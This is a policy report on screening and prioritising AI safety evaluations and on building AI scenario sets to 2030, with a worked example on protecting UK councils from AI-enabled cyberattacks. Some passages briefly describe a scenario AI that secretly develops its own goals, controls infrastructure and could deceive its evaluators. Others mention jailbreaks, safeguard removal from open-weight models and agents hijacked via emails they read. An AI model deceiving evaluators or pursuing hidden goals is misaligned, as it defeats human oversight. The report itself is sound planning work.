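The hardest objection to answer is that shallow tests can give false reassurance. The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated tests are quick to run but often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do. If a programme screens 400 systems and lists 350 as passing, customers and ministers may take the list as proof of safety. The programme should report only that the screen found no reason for full testing, and never use the word "safe". Some people will still misread the result, so the programme also needs to measure how often its screen misses something.

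### A cheap screen followed by full tests

A tiered programme could work as follows:

1. Developers register any model above 10^23 operations, and any tool of whatever size in a listed dangerous field. They give the version, the intended use, the expected number of users and whether they will release the weights.
2. The programme runs short automated tests on each registered system for the risks that its design makes plausible.
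3. A system that trips the screen gets full tests, but only for the risk that tripped it.
4. The programme also gives full tests to a sample of the systems that passed.
5. It screens a system again when the number of users rises sharply, when somebody publishes a better scaffold or when the developer releases the weights.

A system should be tested if it meets any one of these criteria: a general capability score above the best of a year ago, a score close to the danger level on a particular risk, a high rating in a dangerous specialised field, or a very large number of users. The criterion it meets should determine which tests it gets. Wide use, for example, calls for tests of behaviour and safeguards, but doesn't justify running a biological weapons evaluation on an image generator.

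For the screen, the Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that are still hard enough to separate strong models from weaker ones, several phrasings of each question, and a check that the model hasn't seen the answers in training. Testers must also record refusals separately from failures, or a capable model with strong safeguards will seem weak and pass the screen.

In this programme, testers run every full test on the frontier model. They run the full cyber and biology tests on a copy of the open-weight model with its refusals removed. They test the protein design tool together with an agent, and they use synthetic faces to test the image generator's safeguards.

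The distilled model usually needs no testing beyond the screen. If its parent was well below the danger level, the upper-bound argument suggests that the distilled model is unlikely to reach it, and the EU's rule on "similarly safe" models would allow its developer to skip some of the work on similar grounds. If the parent was dangerous and only its safeguards made it acceptable, the distilled model needs full tests, because it may have inherited the dangerous capabilities without the safeguards.

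A numerical example shows how much a screen can save. Suppose the programme registers 400 systems in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. The screen flags 90% of the dangerous systems and, by mistake, 10% of the other 380. It therefore sends 18 + 38 = 56 systems to full testing and misses two. If a screen costs $5,000 and a full test $1 million, the programme spends

400 × $5,000 + 56 × $1 million = $58 million.

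Full tests for all 400 would cost $400 million.

Nobody knows in advance whether the screen will catch 90% of dangerous systems, so the programme needs the sample in step 4. Full tests on 30 of the 344 systems that passed would add $30 million and have only about a one-in-six chance of including at least one of the two missed systems. If the screen caught only half of the dangerous systems, it would miss ten, and a sample of 30 would have about a 60% chance of including at least one. A random sample can therefore expose a bad screen, but a sample with no misses doesn't show that the screen is good. Taking part of the sample from systems that scored just below the cut-off would probably find more misses for the same money.

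### Ranking tests when money is short

Even with a screen, a programme may have more full tests to run than it can afford. It can rank them by

priority = (chance that the result changes a decision × loss avoided if it does) / cost.

A test has little value if everyone already expects the result or if nobody would act on it, for example by delaying a release, adding a safeguard, fixing vulnerable software or removing an app from a store. If an open-weight model is already public, a test can't prevent its release and can only help defenders reduce the losses.

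All the numbers in this table are hypothetical:

| Test | Chance of changing a decision | Loss avoided | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator, safeguards | 50% | $10 million | $20,000 | $5 million | 250 |
| Distilled model, screen only | 1% | $50 million | $5,000 | $0.5 million | 100 |
| Protein design tool with an agent | 10% | $400 million | $500,000 | $40 million | 80 |
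| Open-weight model, cyber | 30% | $40 million | $200,000 | $12 million | 60 |
| Frontier model, all full tests | 20% | $500 million | $2 million | $100 million | 50 |
| Distilled model, full tests | 2% | $50 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |

The image generator comes first because the test is cheap and likely to lead to action, even though the loss at stake is the smallest. Screening the distilled model is worth a hundred times as much per dollar as running the full tests on it straight away.

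Testing the frontier model can be the best use of a limited budget, even though it ranks fifth. With $2 million, a programme that worked down the list would buy the first four tests for $725,000, avoid an expected loss of $57.5 million, and have too little left for the frontier tests. Spending the whole budget on the frontier model would avoid $100 million. When one test takes up most of the budget, evaluators should compare combinations of tests instead of working down the list. With $2.725 million, they could buy the first five and avoid $157.5 million.

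The ranking is no more reliable than the estimates behind it, and the estimate for a catastrophe is the least reliable of these. If the loss from misuse of the frontier model were ten times as large, tests of that model would move from fifth place to first. A programme might reasonably set aside money for testing the frontier model and use the ranking to divide the rest.

Evaluators should also vary the other numbers to see which affect the order. If the protein test has a 1% chance of changing a decision instead of 10%, its priority falls from 80 to 8 and it drops from third place to fifth. Before spending $500,000 on that test, the programme could ask the tool's developer and the relevant government what they would do if the result were bad.

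## How published AI scenarios treat frontier and other systems

The numbers in such a ranking depend on how AI develops over the next few years, which nobody can predict reliably. Governments prepare for this uncertainty with scenario sets, which are small groups of contrasting stories about the same future date. Planners use them to see where a policy would work and where it would fail. Scenario writers who describe how capable AI has become must choose which systems to rate, just as evaluators must choose which to test.

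### How scales of uncertainty produce a set

The British government has published two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. Its science advisers wrote the first in 2023, partly for that year's AI Safety Summit, and released it in April 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) sets out their method:

1. They consulted more than 70 experts, listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.
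2. For each of the five, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Two outcomes on five scales give 2^5 = 32 combinations.
3. They discarded combinations whose parts did not fit together, which left 13.
4. Experts voted on the 13 to help choose five that were diverse and interesting.
5. The team wrote a story for each and scored it from 1 to 5 on every scale.

The scenarios contain no new British policies, so officials can add a policy to each one and ask how well it would work. They can also plan backwards from a future they want, or test a plan against a sudden shock. The scenarios are not predictions and have no probabilities attached, so it would be wrong to read a set of five as giving each a 20% chance.

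### Different outcomes at the same frontier capability

The second set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, came out in June 2026. It has six scales, because the Office now scores job losses separately from adoption. The capability scale covers only the most capable general-purpose systems. The scenarios cover open-weight models mainly through the distribution scale, which measures how many companies and countries compete at the frontier and how easily people can get access. They cover cheaper general models and specialised systems mainly through the adoption scale.

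The scenario narratives give these scores:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

An annex gives Slow Burn 2 for distribution instead of 3, so a difference of one point doesn't mean much.

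The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios describe equally capable frontier systems in almost the same words. In Slow Burn, few firms have successfully integrated AI, and defences generally keep pace with attacks. In Open Frontier, open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. Most businesses don't need anything better, and a shortage of computing power pushes them towards these cheaper models. More firms adopt AI as a result, but attackers can remove the models' safeguards, and attacks generally outpace defences.

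Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a capability score. In Augmented Growth, several American companies lead, people remain involved in most tasks and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly all the market and unemployment rises to recession levels. A scenario with stronger frontier systems can have a lower job-loss score. Augmented Growth scores 2, while Open Frontier, which has weaker frontier systems, scores 3.

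The pairs show that the Office and its advisers found it plausible that the same frontier capability could lead to very different outcomes. They are not evidence that it will, because the authors chose the scores and built in some of the variation to make the scenarios contrast. A correlation calculated from the table would measure the authors' assumptions. SaferAI's comparison of refusals in two real models is better evidence on this point.

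The scores can't show that open-weight models alone cause the difference between Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Open Frontier also has a conflict in East Asia and less public opposition to AI, and either could change the outcome. Its open-weight models are close to the frontier, so the scenario provides little evidence about a world where most people use much weaker ones.

### What the adoption scale leaves out

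The Office generally assumes that higher capability will bring higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. It accepts that restricted access, laws or slow-moving organisations could prevent this, but none of its scenarios shows that happening. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more scores at least 4 on adoption, and the two scenarios with a capability score of 1 score no higher than 3 on adoption. No scenario therefore describes a future in which powerful systems exist but few people use them. The set also omits a future in which frontier progress slows while cheap models spread through the whole economy.

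A low adoption score can also hide a serious effect of wide use. In Slow Burn, capability and adoption both have the lowest possible scores, yet many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. The lowest adoption score, 1, still means that AI is widely used, though mostly for certain tasks and with little autonomy. An evaluator who looked only at the scores might decide that companions did not need attention.

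The scale also doesn't record which systems people have adopted. In Take-Off, the leading AI system has secretly developed its own goals and controls critical infrastructure, while the public has models about six months behind the frontier. An adoption score of 4 covers both. Tests of the public models could miss the danger from the leading system, but testing only that system would not show how the public models affect their users.

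A reader can work out roughly what the cheaper general models can do if a scenario gives their lag behind the frontier and the rate of progress. The reader needs both because, as the Office notes, a six-month lag matters less when progress is slow. But only some of the Office's scenarios quantify the lag. Transformation Economy puts open-weight models about 18 months behind, well beyond recent estimates of three to ten months, while Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe the gap only as having narrowed.

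### Specialised systems in the first British set

Specialised systems and large numbers of weaker ones played a bigger part in the 2023 scenarios. The last column of this table shows what happened to each scenario in the 2026 set, according to the new report's annex:

| Scenario in the first set | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation | In the 2026 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
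| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Merged into Take-Off |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Transformation Economy |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Open Frontier |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Take-Off |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Slow Burn |

Capability scores from the two sets are not comparable because the Office redefined the ends of the scale. A 3 in AI "Wild West" meant AI that could clone voices and make long, convincing videos, while a 1 in the 2026 set means AI that outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The Office lowered the score from 3 to 1 for Open Frontier to indicate slower progress from a much higher starting point, not a weaker system.

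AI Disrupts the Workforce is the clearest example of a scenario centred on specialised systems. Because data centres and good training data are in short supply, companies adapt their models to particular jobs, including as robots and autonomous vehicles. Job losses are concentrated in fields such as IT, accounting and transport, and set off a public backlash. In its policy advice for this scenario, the Government Office for Science recommended that planning for such upheavals include narrow systems.

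A single capability score can mislead readers when a system's abilities are uneven. The scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce scores 4 out of 5, although its systems are strong at narrow jobs and weaker at general ones. The top of the first set's scale was an early form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks. A reader who saw only the score would therefore expect something close to general intelligence. A score for general ability alone would have been lower, and a reader might then have underestimated the job losses.

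In Transformation Economy, its closest successor, general systems do most of the automation. The Government Office for Science explains why it raised the adoption score from 3 to 5 but does not comment on the switch from specialised to general systems. The switch is reasonable for office work, because general models have improved a lot since 2023 and now do much of what the first authors expected from specialised ones. It is harder to justify for biology or driving, where specialised systems still lead on some tasks.

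The update removed more of Unpredictable Advanced AI. In that scenario, open-source developers combine several capable but narrow systems into autonomous agents, and the large companies take weeks to catch up. This is a far more powerful version of the combinations SecureBio tested. In Take-Off, the danger comes from one leading American system, and the major developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. An evaluator using only the 2026 set would find no scenario about combining specialised systems. The merger also removed the only scenario with very high capability and low use.

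In AI "Wild West", criminals use many different moderately capable tools for fraud, identity theft and disinformation, and the police struggle with the volume. Mainstream companies have fairly effective safety systems, so tests of their best models would miss much of the problem. Open Frontier also describes misuse, but its attackers have models that can automate weeks-long cyber campaigns.

Both reports warn that misuse could grow even if AI stays less capable, especially if there are many different weaker systems that are hard to regulate. The 2023 report used this warning to explain why experts associated lower capability with less safety. The 2026 report repeats it almost unchanged, but under the heading "Higher security", which links lower capability to better security and so contradicts the warning. The text is a better guide than the heading because it gives a reason.

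### How the health department adapted the scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning. It treated high AI capability as given, reasoning that what matters for health services is how they use and govern advanced AI, not whether it exists. It chose the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, extended each further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and AI companies about them.

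Two of the department's three scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, score 3 on capability, meaning AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. Take-Off scores 5, meaning AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If a hospital plan works in Augmented Growth but fails in Take-Off, stronger AI might be the reason. If the plan fails in only one of the two scenarios that score 3, frontier capability can't explain the difference. Those two scenarios differ by four points on global cooperation and two points each on distribution and job losses.

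By assuming advanced AI, the department left out Open Frontier, the scenario that covers open-weight models most fully. A hospital might want such a model because it can run it on its own computers and keep patients' records there. Specialised systems matter too, and the first British report mentions cancer imaging as an existing use. The department adapted the other scales in ways that could bring these systems back in. It considers whether the health system has the infrastructure to run AI under access, and whether hospitals become locked in to one supplier under adoption, both of which depend on which models the hospitals choose.

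### The OECD's nine ability scales

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capability using nine OECD scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on economic policy, took the scales from human psychology and developed them with more than 50 outside experts.

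The paper has four main scenarios, each with two variants in which some abilities progress faster or slower than expected. Here are five of the nine scales, for the main scenarios and three of the variants:

| Scenario or variant for 2030 | Language | Problem solving | Vision | Physical manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls (same as late 2024) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
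| Variant: AI as a Narrow Tool | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Slows | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Variant: Simple Robots | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Progress Continues | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Variant: Digital-Only AI | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Accelerates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

A single scale based on the overall pace of progress would put the Digital-Only AI scenario, a version of Progress Continues, ahead of Simple Robots, a version of Progress Slows. That order would be wrong for someone planning for robots in warehouses or care homes.

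It is less clear whether a row describes one system or the best system for each ability. According to the notes to the tables, the scores are levels that "AI systems might achieve", which suggests the best system for each ability. The paper also estimates how long a car can drive without human help, which supports this reading because people would normally look for that ability in a specialised system. But the narratives often describe a single kind of advanced system that can write, plan and control robots. When Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, they asked separately about peak performance on each ability and about the most generally capable individual system or network of systems, but the published scores don't separate the two.

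Suppose the best language model scores 4 on language and 1 on physical manipulation, and the best robot scores 1 and 3. Taking the best score for each ability gives a profile of 4 and 3, which no single system has. Fowler and colleagues' score for the best choice per question has the same structure. Such a profile suits a planner who expects people to combine systems, but it would mislead one who wants to know what a single agent could do without help.

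Some specialised systems also do not clearly fit any of the nine scales. The scales measure human abilities, and designing a protein or forecasting a hurricane's path is not a basic human ability like language or vision. A protein model might get some credit for problem solving, but evaluators would learn little from that about its potential for misuse. The OECD acknowledges limitations in the framework and has released the scales as a beta version.

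AI as a Narrow Tool is the variant that deals most directly with specialised systems. AI improves at limited tasks such as coding, mathematics, medical diagnosis and materials design, while general progress stalls. AI has already passed the level that Progress Stalls describes for 2030, which is completing software tasks that take a person about four hours, with at least a 50% success rate. The British report cites a measurement of about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper.

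Specialised systems could improve just as much in a future where general progress continues. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed were unsure whether general or specialised systems would be more effective, and the paper describes a mixture as plausible. A useful variant of Progress Continues would have specialised systems stay well ahead in a few fields.

### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

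The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios in 2025, ranging from a new "AI winter", when progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, when AI advances extremely fast. CFG's *The future of AI* explores what each would mean for economic growth, geopolitics, the social contract, security and human agency. Like the British scenarios, CFG's connect progress in AI to effects on society, which the OECD's scores leave out.

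CFG tracks factors such as the availability of computing power and competition between organisations across all five scenarios, and it used Epoch AI's work for its expectations about growth in computing power. These factors are good guides to how fast large general models improve, but they are much less informative about specialised tools, many of which take little computing power to train. A planner using CFG's assumptions about computing power would still need to ask how good the best protein design tool was in each scenario.

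### The case for one frontier scale

A single scale is easy to explain, which matters when scenarios are written for officials who do not specialise in AI. The first British report points out that every future will contain a broad range of capabilities and uses, and that describing them all in detail would make the scenarios useless to policymakers. One scale also gives departments a common reference point. If the health and transport departments each chose the systems that mattered most to them, "high capability" could mean a diagnostic tool in one plan and a driverless lorry in the other.

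Extra scales also add work, because each scale has two outcomes and so doubles the number of combinations. The six scales of 2026 have 64 combinations. Replacing the capability scale with separate ones for frontier, sub-frontier and specialised systems would make eight scales and 256 combinations. In 2023, about 41% of the combinations passed the consistency check. At the same rate, experts would have to vote on about 104 possible scenarios instead of 13. The real number would be lower, because some combinations are impossible, such as a sub-frontier model that is stronger than the frontier.

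Even the OECD's four main scenarios differ mainly in the overall pace of progress. Nine scales with two outcomes each would give 512 combinations, but the scenarios assume that the different abilities will keep progressing at roughly their current relative rates. The variants cover some exceptions to this assumption.

These are good reasons to keep one frontier scale for general models, provided that each scenario also says how far cheaper models lag behind. Cheaper general models tend to follow the frontier, so a reader who knows the frontier level, the lag and the rate of progress can estimate what the cheaper models can do. This method doesn't work for specialised systems. A frontier score of 3 doesn't show whether robots can work safely in homes or whether a free biological tool can help design a virus, so a set of scenarios meant to cover those questions has to describe specialised systems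 separately.

Planners can use the published scenarios to test a policy of evaluating only the strongest general model. In Take-Off, the policy covers the right system, but that system is skilled at deception and might pass the evaluation. In Transformation Economy, it covers the systems that most people use, because two companies supply them. It works less well in Open Frontier, where attackers can alter open-weight models after release, and it could miss the cause of most job losses in AI Disrupts the Workforce. Open Frontier scores 1 on capability, Transformation Economy 3 and Take-Off 5, so the capability score alone would not show where the policy fails.

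## Building a scenario set that covers all three kinds of system

The published sets mostly vary the strongest general model, so a team whose decision depends on open-weight models or specialised tools may need to build its own scenarios. The work has seven steps:

1. Name the decision that the scenarios must inform.
2. Choose the variables that could change that decision.
3. Give each variable two or three levels.
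4. Remove combinations of levels that cannot coexist.
5. Pick a few of the remaining combinations that differ as much as possible.
6. Write a narrative for each.
7. Attach indicators that show which future is arriving.

The example below is an invented British government plan to protect small public bodies, such as district councils, from cyberattack until 2030. The timetable and rates of progress are also invented, but the threat and the existing grants are real.

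### The decision

Redcar and Cleveland council had no insurance when ransomware hit it in February 2020. The attack disabled its online services for several weeks and cost an estimated £8.4 million (The MJ, *Councils vulnerable to online attacks, MPs told*). In November 2025 an attack disrupted phone lines and other systems at two London councils, Westminster and Kensington and Chelsea (Think Digital Partners, *London councils hit by coordinated cyberattacks as NCSC steps in*, 2025).

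The ministry responsible for local government has given 192 councils £19.9 million for cyber security, an average of about £104,000 each, according to MHCLG Digital's *Supporting local government to reduce cyber risk through targeted interventions* (2025). In a roadmap called *Joined up standards and approaches*, the government promises councils further support by the end of 2026.

Suppose ministers must now decide when to start a larger round of work, in which councils replace unsupported software, separate their backups from the main network and learn to install security fixes faster. The work takes 12 months to reach every council. The first proposal is to start only once tests show that the strongest general model can break into a defended council network.

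"When should the work start?" is a better question for a scenario set than "How will AI affect councils?", because councils can use each scenario to check whether a start date is too late. Some of the plan doesn't need scenarios. Whatever happens to AI, councils need protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic. The National Cyber Security Centre has warned that Russian-aligned activists keep targeting local government with these attacks, and Local Government Lawyer's *Russian state-aligned hackers are targeting local government in UK* notes that they are typically unsophisticated.

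### The variables and their levels

*The Futures Toolkit*, the Government Office for Science's guide to this kind of work, has planners chart each possible influence by its importance and certainty. Important influences become scenario variables if they are uncertain, and belong in every scenario if they are fairly certain. Council mergers are an example of a fairly certain influence. Toy (2026), in *Majority believe local government reorganisation will increase organisational cyber security risk*, writes that district and county councils are preparing to merge into single-tier authorities over the next two years. Every scenario should therefore have councils joining up their computer systems while the security work continues.

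The toolkit recommends looking at least five years ahead, and usually 10 to 20. A plan to 2030 covers less time than that, but AI changes fast enough for the scenarios to differ greatly by then.

Four variables could change the start date or the content of the work:

| Variable | Levels | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier progress | Slow, continued or take-off | How soon the strongest general model can break into a defended council network |
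| Capability lag | 3 months, or 18 months and longer | How soon criminals can run a model that does the same |
| Specialised attack tools | Behind or ahead of general models | Whether tests of general models give any warning |
| Reach | Limited or wide | How many councils let AI agents read their email and records |

The levels give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The 3-month lag is at the bottom of the range researchers have measured recently. The 18-month lag comes from one of the British government's scenarios and is well above that range.

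### Checking which combinations can coexist

Morphological analysis lists every combination of several variables and discards the inconsistent ones. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains how to do this without reading every combination. The team takes two variables at a time and checks whether each level of one can coexist with each level of the other. It then discards every combination that contains an incompatible pair.

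If variable i has vᵢ levels, then:

combinations = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N

pairs to check = the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every two variables i and j

The council example has 6 + 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 30 pairs, which is more than its 24 combinations, so the method saves no reading here. It does save reading on larger problems. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, mentions a case with seven variables of six levels each, which has 279,936 combinations but only 21 × 36 = 756 pairs. Even in a small example, the checks make the team give a reason for each exclusion.

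Ritchey distinguishes three kinds of reason for ruling out a pair. The first is logical contradiction. For example, a Swedish bomb-shelter policy could not build only in the largest cities and also give everyone shelter of the same quality. The second is conflict with what people know about the world, as in a disaster strategy that relies on preventing earthquakes. The third is a judgement about what people ought to do. Swedish fire chiefs said rescue services could easily get specialised equipment without training their staff to use it, but that this would be bad policy. Ritchey warns against presenting such a judgement as an impossibility. He rates each pair as possible, on the boundary or impossible, and has the team record its reasons as it rates them.

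The British toolkit uses a simpler grid. A "no" means that two outcomes would not happen together, and a "yes" marks the pairs whose outcomes affect each other most strongly or interestingly. A team should judge separately whether a pair is possible and whether it is interesting, because a pair that seems dull could still happen and may matter a great deal to a different decision.

CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* used nine yes/no variables, which have 2^9 = 512 combinations. The four exclusions it describes would leave 210. One of them removed futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. CFG says it excluded these futures because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because they are unlikely. For the councils, the same exclusion would remove any future in which cheap models mainly help defenders.

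Another of CFG's exclusions depends on a term that CFG defines inconsistently. Its table defines a "narrow" American lead over China as less than one year, but the explanation of the exclusion defines it as at least one year. The exclusion rules out combining a narrow lead with one developer being a year ahead of all its rivals, unless there is an international agreement. This makes sense for an American developer under the table's definition, but under the other definition the two conditions don't conflict.

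Checking pairs also exposes vague variables. Ritchey calls this "garbage detection". Suppose the council team had defined reach only as "how widely people use AI". Wide reach probably couldn't coexist with an 18-month lag if it meant criminals using the newest capabilities, but it easily could if it meant councils using AI agents for their own work. The team would find that its members had meant different things by "reach", and would settle on the definition in the table.

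### Whether take-off rules out better specialised tools

Some teams would exclude the pair "take-off" and "specialised tools ahead". This removes 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, one for each mix of lag and reach, and leaves 20. They would argue that in a take-off, general models become so good at everything that no specialised tool can keep up. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, for example, the leading systems have a substantial advantage over humans in cybersecurity.

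But a model can beat every human expert and still perform worse than a system built for one task. Many specialised tools are also adapted general models, and faster general progress would improve them too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, which MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* names alongside Mythos, appears to be one. A tool counts as "ahead" if it reaches the danger level even a month before any general model does. A long lead is hard to imagine during a take-off, but a short one is plausible. The pair is therefore a borderline case on Ritchey's scale, and the team should keep all 24 combinations.

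The scenario set should also keep take-off with a 3-month lag, even though open models fall further behind in the British Take-Off scenario, where the main developers stop releasing open-weight models. After strong open-weight releases from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, CFG added an ending to its own take-off scenario in which many developers around the world take part. It also notes that poor security at AI companies could let model weights leak.

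The team should also avoid counting the same reason twice. For example, the lag already covers access, so possible government restrictions on the best models are not a separate reason to say that take-off conflicts with wide reach. Ritchey advises asking whether each pair of variables affect each other directly, because treating an indirect link as direct can eliminate futures that are possible.

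There is no target number of exclusions, so having so few doesn't necessarily mean the team has been too lenient. According to Ritchey, the method typically removes 90% to 99% of combinations, but scenarios about the distant future often keep many more because people can confidently rule out so little. AI in 2030 is similarly hard to predict, even though 2030 is not distant.

### Picking four and writing them up

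One way to choose scenarios that differ is to count the variables on which each two disagree. These four do as well as any set of four can:

| Scenario | Frontier progress | Lag | Specialised tools | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists Lead | Slow | 18 months | Ahead | Limited |
| Long Gap | Continued | 18 months | Behind | Wide |
| Short Gap | Continued | 3 months | Ahead | Wide |
| Fast Frontier | Take-off | 3 months | Behind | Limited |

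The four scenarios make six pairs. Five pairs differ on three variables each, and the sixth, Long Gap and Short Gap, differs on two, which gives 17 differences in total. No set of four scenarios could have more, because the three variables with two levels can each separate at most four pairs and the one with three levels can separate at most five (4 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 17). Other sets also reach 17, and the team should choose the one whose scenarios test its decision hardest. Fast Frontier, for example, combines very capable AI with councils that hardly use it, a combination that none of the British government's scenarios includes.

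The toolkit advises against names that favour one future. To help people imagine each future, it suggests describing a day in somebody's life or inventing newspaper headlines. *The changing cyber threat profile and potential impact on local councils* (2026), a study published by the government, identifies risks to sensitive data and the continuity of services, so the narratives for councils should cover both.

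A narrative should leave out the plan it will test. Fast Frontier could begin like this: "In February 2029 a frontier model breaks into a defended test network for the first time. By May, criminals are running an open-weight model that can do the same. Most councils don't use AI agents, because they have spent their computing budgets on mergers. This leaves attackers fewer agents to hijack, but it also means most councils install security fixes without automated help."

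### A plan that passes a frontier-only test

To stress-test a plan, the toolkit gives each scenario to a group of people, who decide whether the plan would work there, need changing or be redundant. They may not alter the scenario to help the plan. An exercise with up to 16 people takes about two hours. In the council example, part of the answer is arithmetic:

spare months = warning + delay − 12

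The warning is the time from the start of the work to protect councils until the first AI system can break into a defended council network, which is the danger level. The delay is the time from then until criminals have that ability. The work takes 12 months. A negative result means that the warning and delay add up to less than 12 months, so criminals have the ability before every council is protected.

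If the team had used only three scenarios (slow progress, continued progress and take-off), it would still have had to assume a lag, perhaps without noticing. If it assumed 18 months and ignored specialised tools, waiting for the test would work in all three. The 12 months of work would start without warning, when the frontier model reaches the danger level, and finish with six months to spare (0 + 18 − 12). Faster progress would bring the start date forward but not change the margin. With a 3-month lag, the last councils would be unprotected until nine months after criminals have the ability.

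The government could start work earlier, when any system, general or specialised, comes within 14 points of the danger level on a cyber index. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, a rate borrowed from Epoch AI's estimate for general capability, this should give a year's warning. The warning would be 24 months if progress were slow, at 7 points a year, but only 4 months in a take-off at 42 points a year.

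The table shows the spare months under each plan. The first two columns of results assume that specialised tools are behind. The last column assumes that criminals get a specialised tool as soon as it reaches the danger level, so the lag makes no difference.

| Plan and frontier progress | 18-month lag | 3-month lag | Specialised tools ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the test, at any rate of progress | +6 | −9 | −12 or worse |
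| Start early, slow | +30 | +15 | +12 |
| Start early, continued | +18 | +3 | 0 |
| Start early, take-off | +10 | −5 | −8 |

Waiting for the test works in only 6 of the 24 combinations, and all the scenarios in the frontier-only set happened to come from those six. Starting early works in 18 and fails in six, all of which combine take-off with a short lag, better specialised tools or both. A team that had excluded both of the pairs discussed above would have removed exactly these six failures and concluded that starting early always works. These counts are not probabilities, because nobody has shown that the 24 combinations are equally likely.

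The calculation also assumes that safeguards stop criminals from using the closed frontier model itself. If somebody finds a reliable jailbreak, the delay could be close to zero even when open-weight models are far behind.

A missed deadline leaves only some councils exposed for the whole period. If the work reaches councils at a steady pace, a quarter of them are protected after three months. With a 3-month lag, waiting for the test leaves the average council exposed for about 3.4 months and the last ones exposed for nine months. Protecting the weakest councils first would reduce the damage further.

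Reach affects what the work must include, but not its timing. In Long Gap, the government has time to fix every council's software, but attackers could still hijack AI agents through the emails the agents read. When reach is wide, the plan also needs limits on what councils' agents may read and send.

A third option is to start now and finish by the end of 2027. It doesn't depend on a trigger and fails only if criminals get the ability before then. If the work cost the same per council as the existing grants, protecting 192 councils would cost less than three attacks on the scale of Redcar's. The real cost would probably be higher, and no programme prevents every attack. But most of the work also protects against ordinary criminals, so the money would not be wasted if AI progress stalled.

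Recent events also favour starting now. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes a June warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep AI's offensive abilities out of criminals' hands. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned unreleased Firefox fixes into working attacks, which shows that even an organisation that installs every update on the day it arrives can be too late. Councils therefore need backups and a way to keep services running during an attack, as well as faster updates.

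### Three designs compared

The council team could have used the simplest design, with one scale for the frontier and another for adoption, as in the British government's sets. This would have produced 3 × 2 = 6 combinations, but the team would have found the problem with waiting for the test only if somebody had happened to write a short lag into one of the narratives. The design suits a decision that depends mainly on the strongest models, or a field in which cheaper models follow at a steady distance and specialised tools matter little.

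Another design fixes the frontier at one level and varies everything else, as the British health department did. Fixing it at continued progress leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The plan to wait for the test fails in six of them, and differences in the frontier can't explain those failures because it is the same in all eight. But the plan to start early passes all eight, so the team would never see that it fails in a take-off. Fixing the frontier is a good choice when a plan works at any rate of progress, or when the team has strong grounds for expecting a particular level.

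Separate variables for the frontier, the lag and specialised tools give 24 combinations and reveal the faults in both plans. CFG's set comes closest to this design because it has a separate variable for powerful open-weight models. But that variable only records whether anyone has published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^27 operations. Such a model might be three months behind the frontier if progress is slow and years behind after a take-off, so the variable does not measure the lag. CFG includes biological design tools only in its safeguards variable, which records whether the safeguards on closed frontier models and on these tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse. A future in which the frontier models are well protected and the biological tools are unprotected would not fit neatly into either category.

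Separate variables are worth the effort for the councils because they can discuss 30 pairs in a day or two. A team with less time could assume continued progress at the frontier, choose the plan that does best, and then test that plan under take-off. In this example, that one extra test would reveal the problem with starting early.

### Indicators

The Government Office for Science tells users of its scenarios to ask how they would know which future was coming and what they would need to measure. The stress test helps to answer this, because it shows which readings would change the plan:

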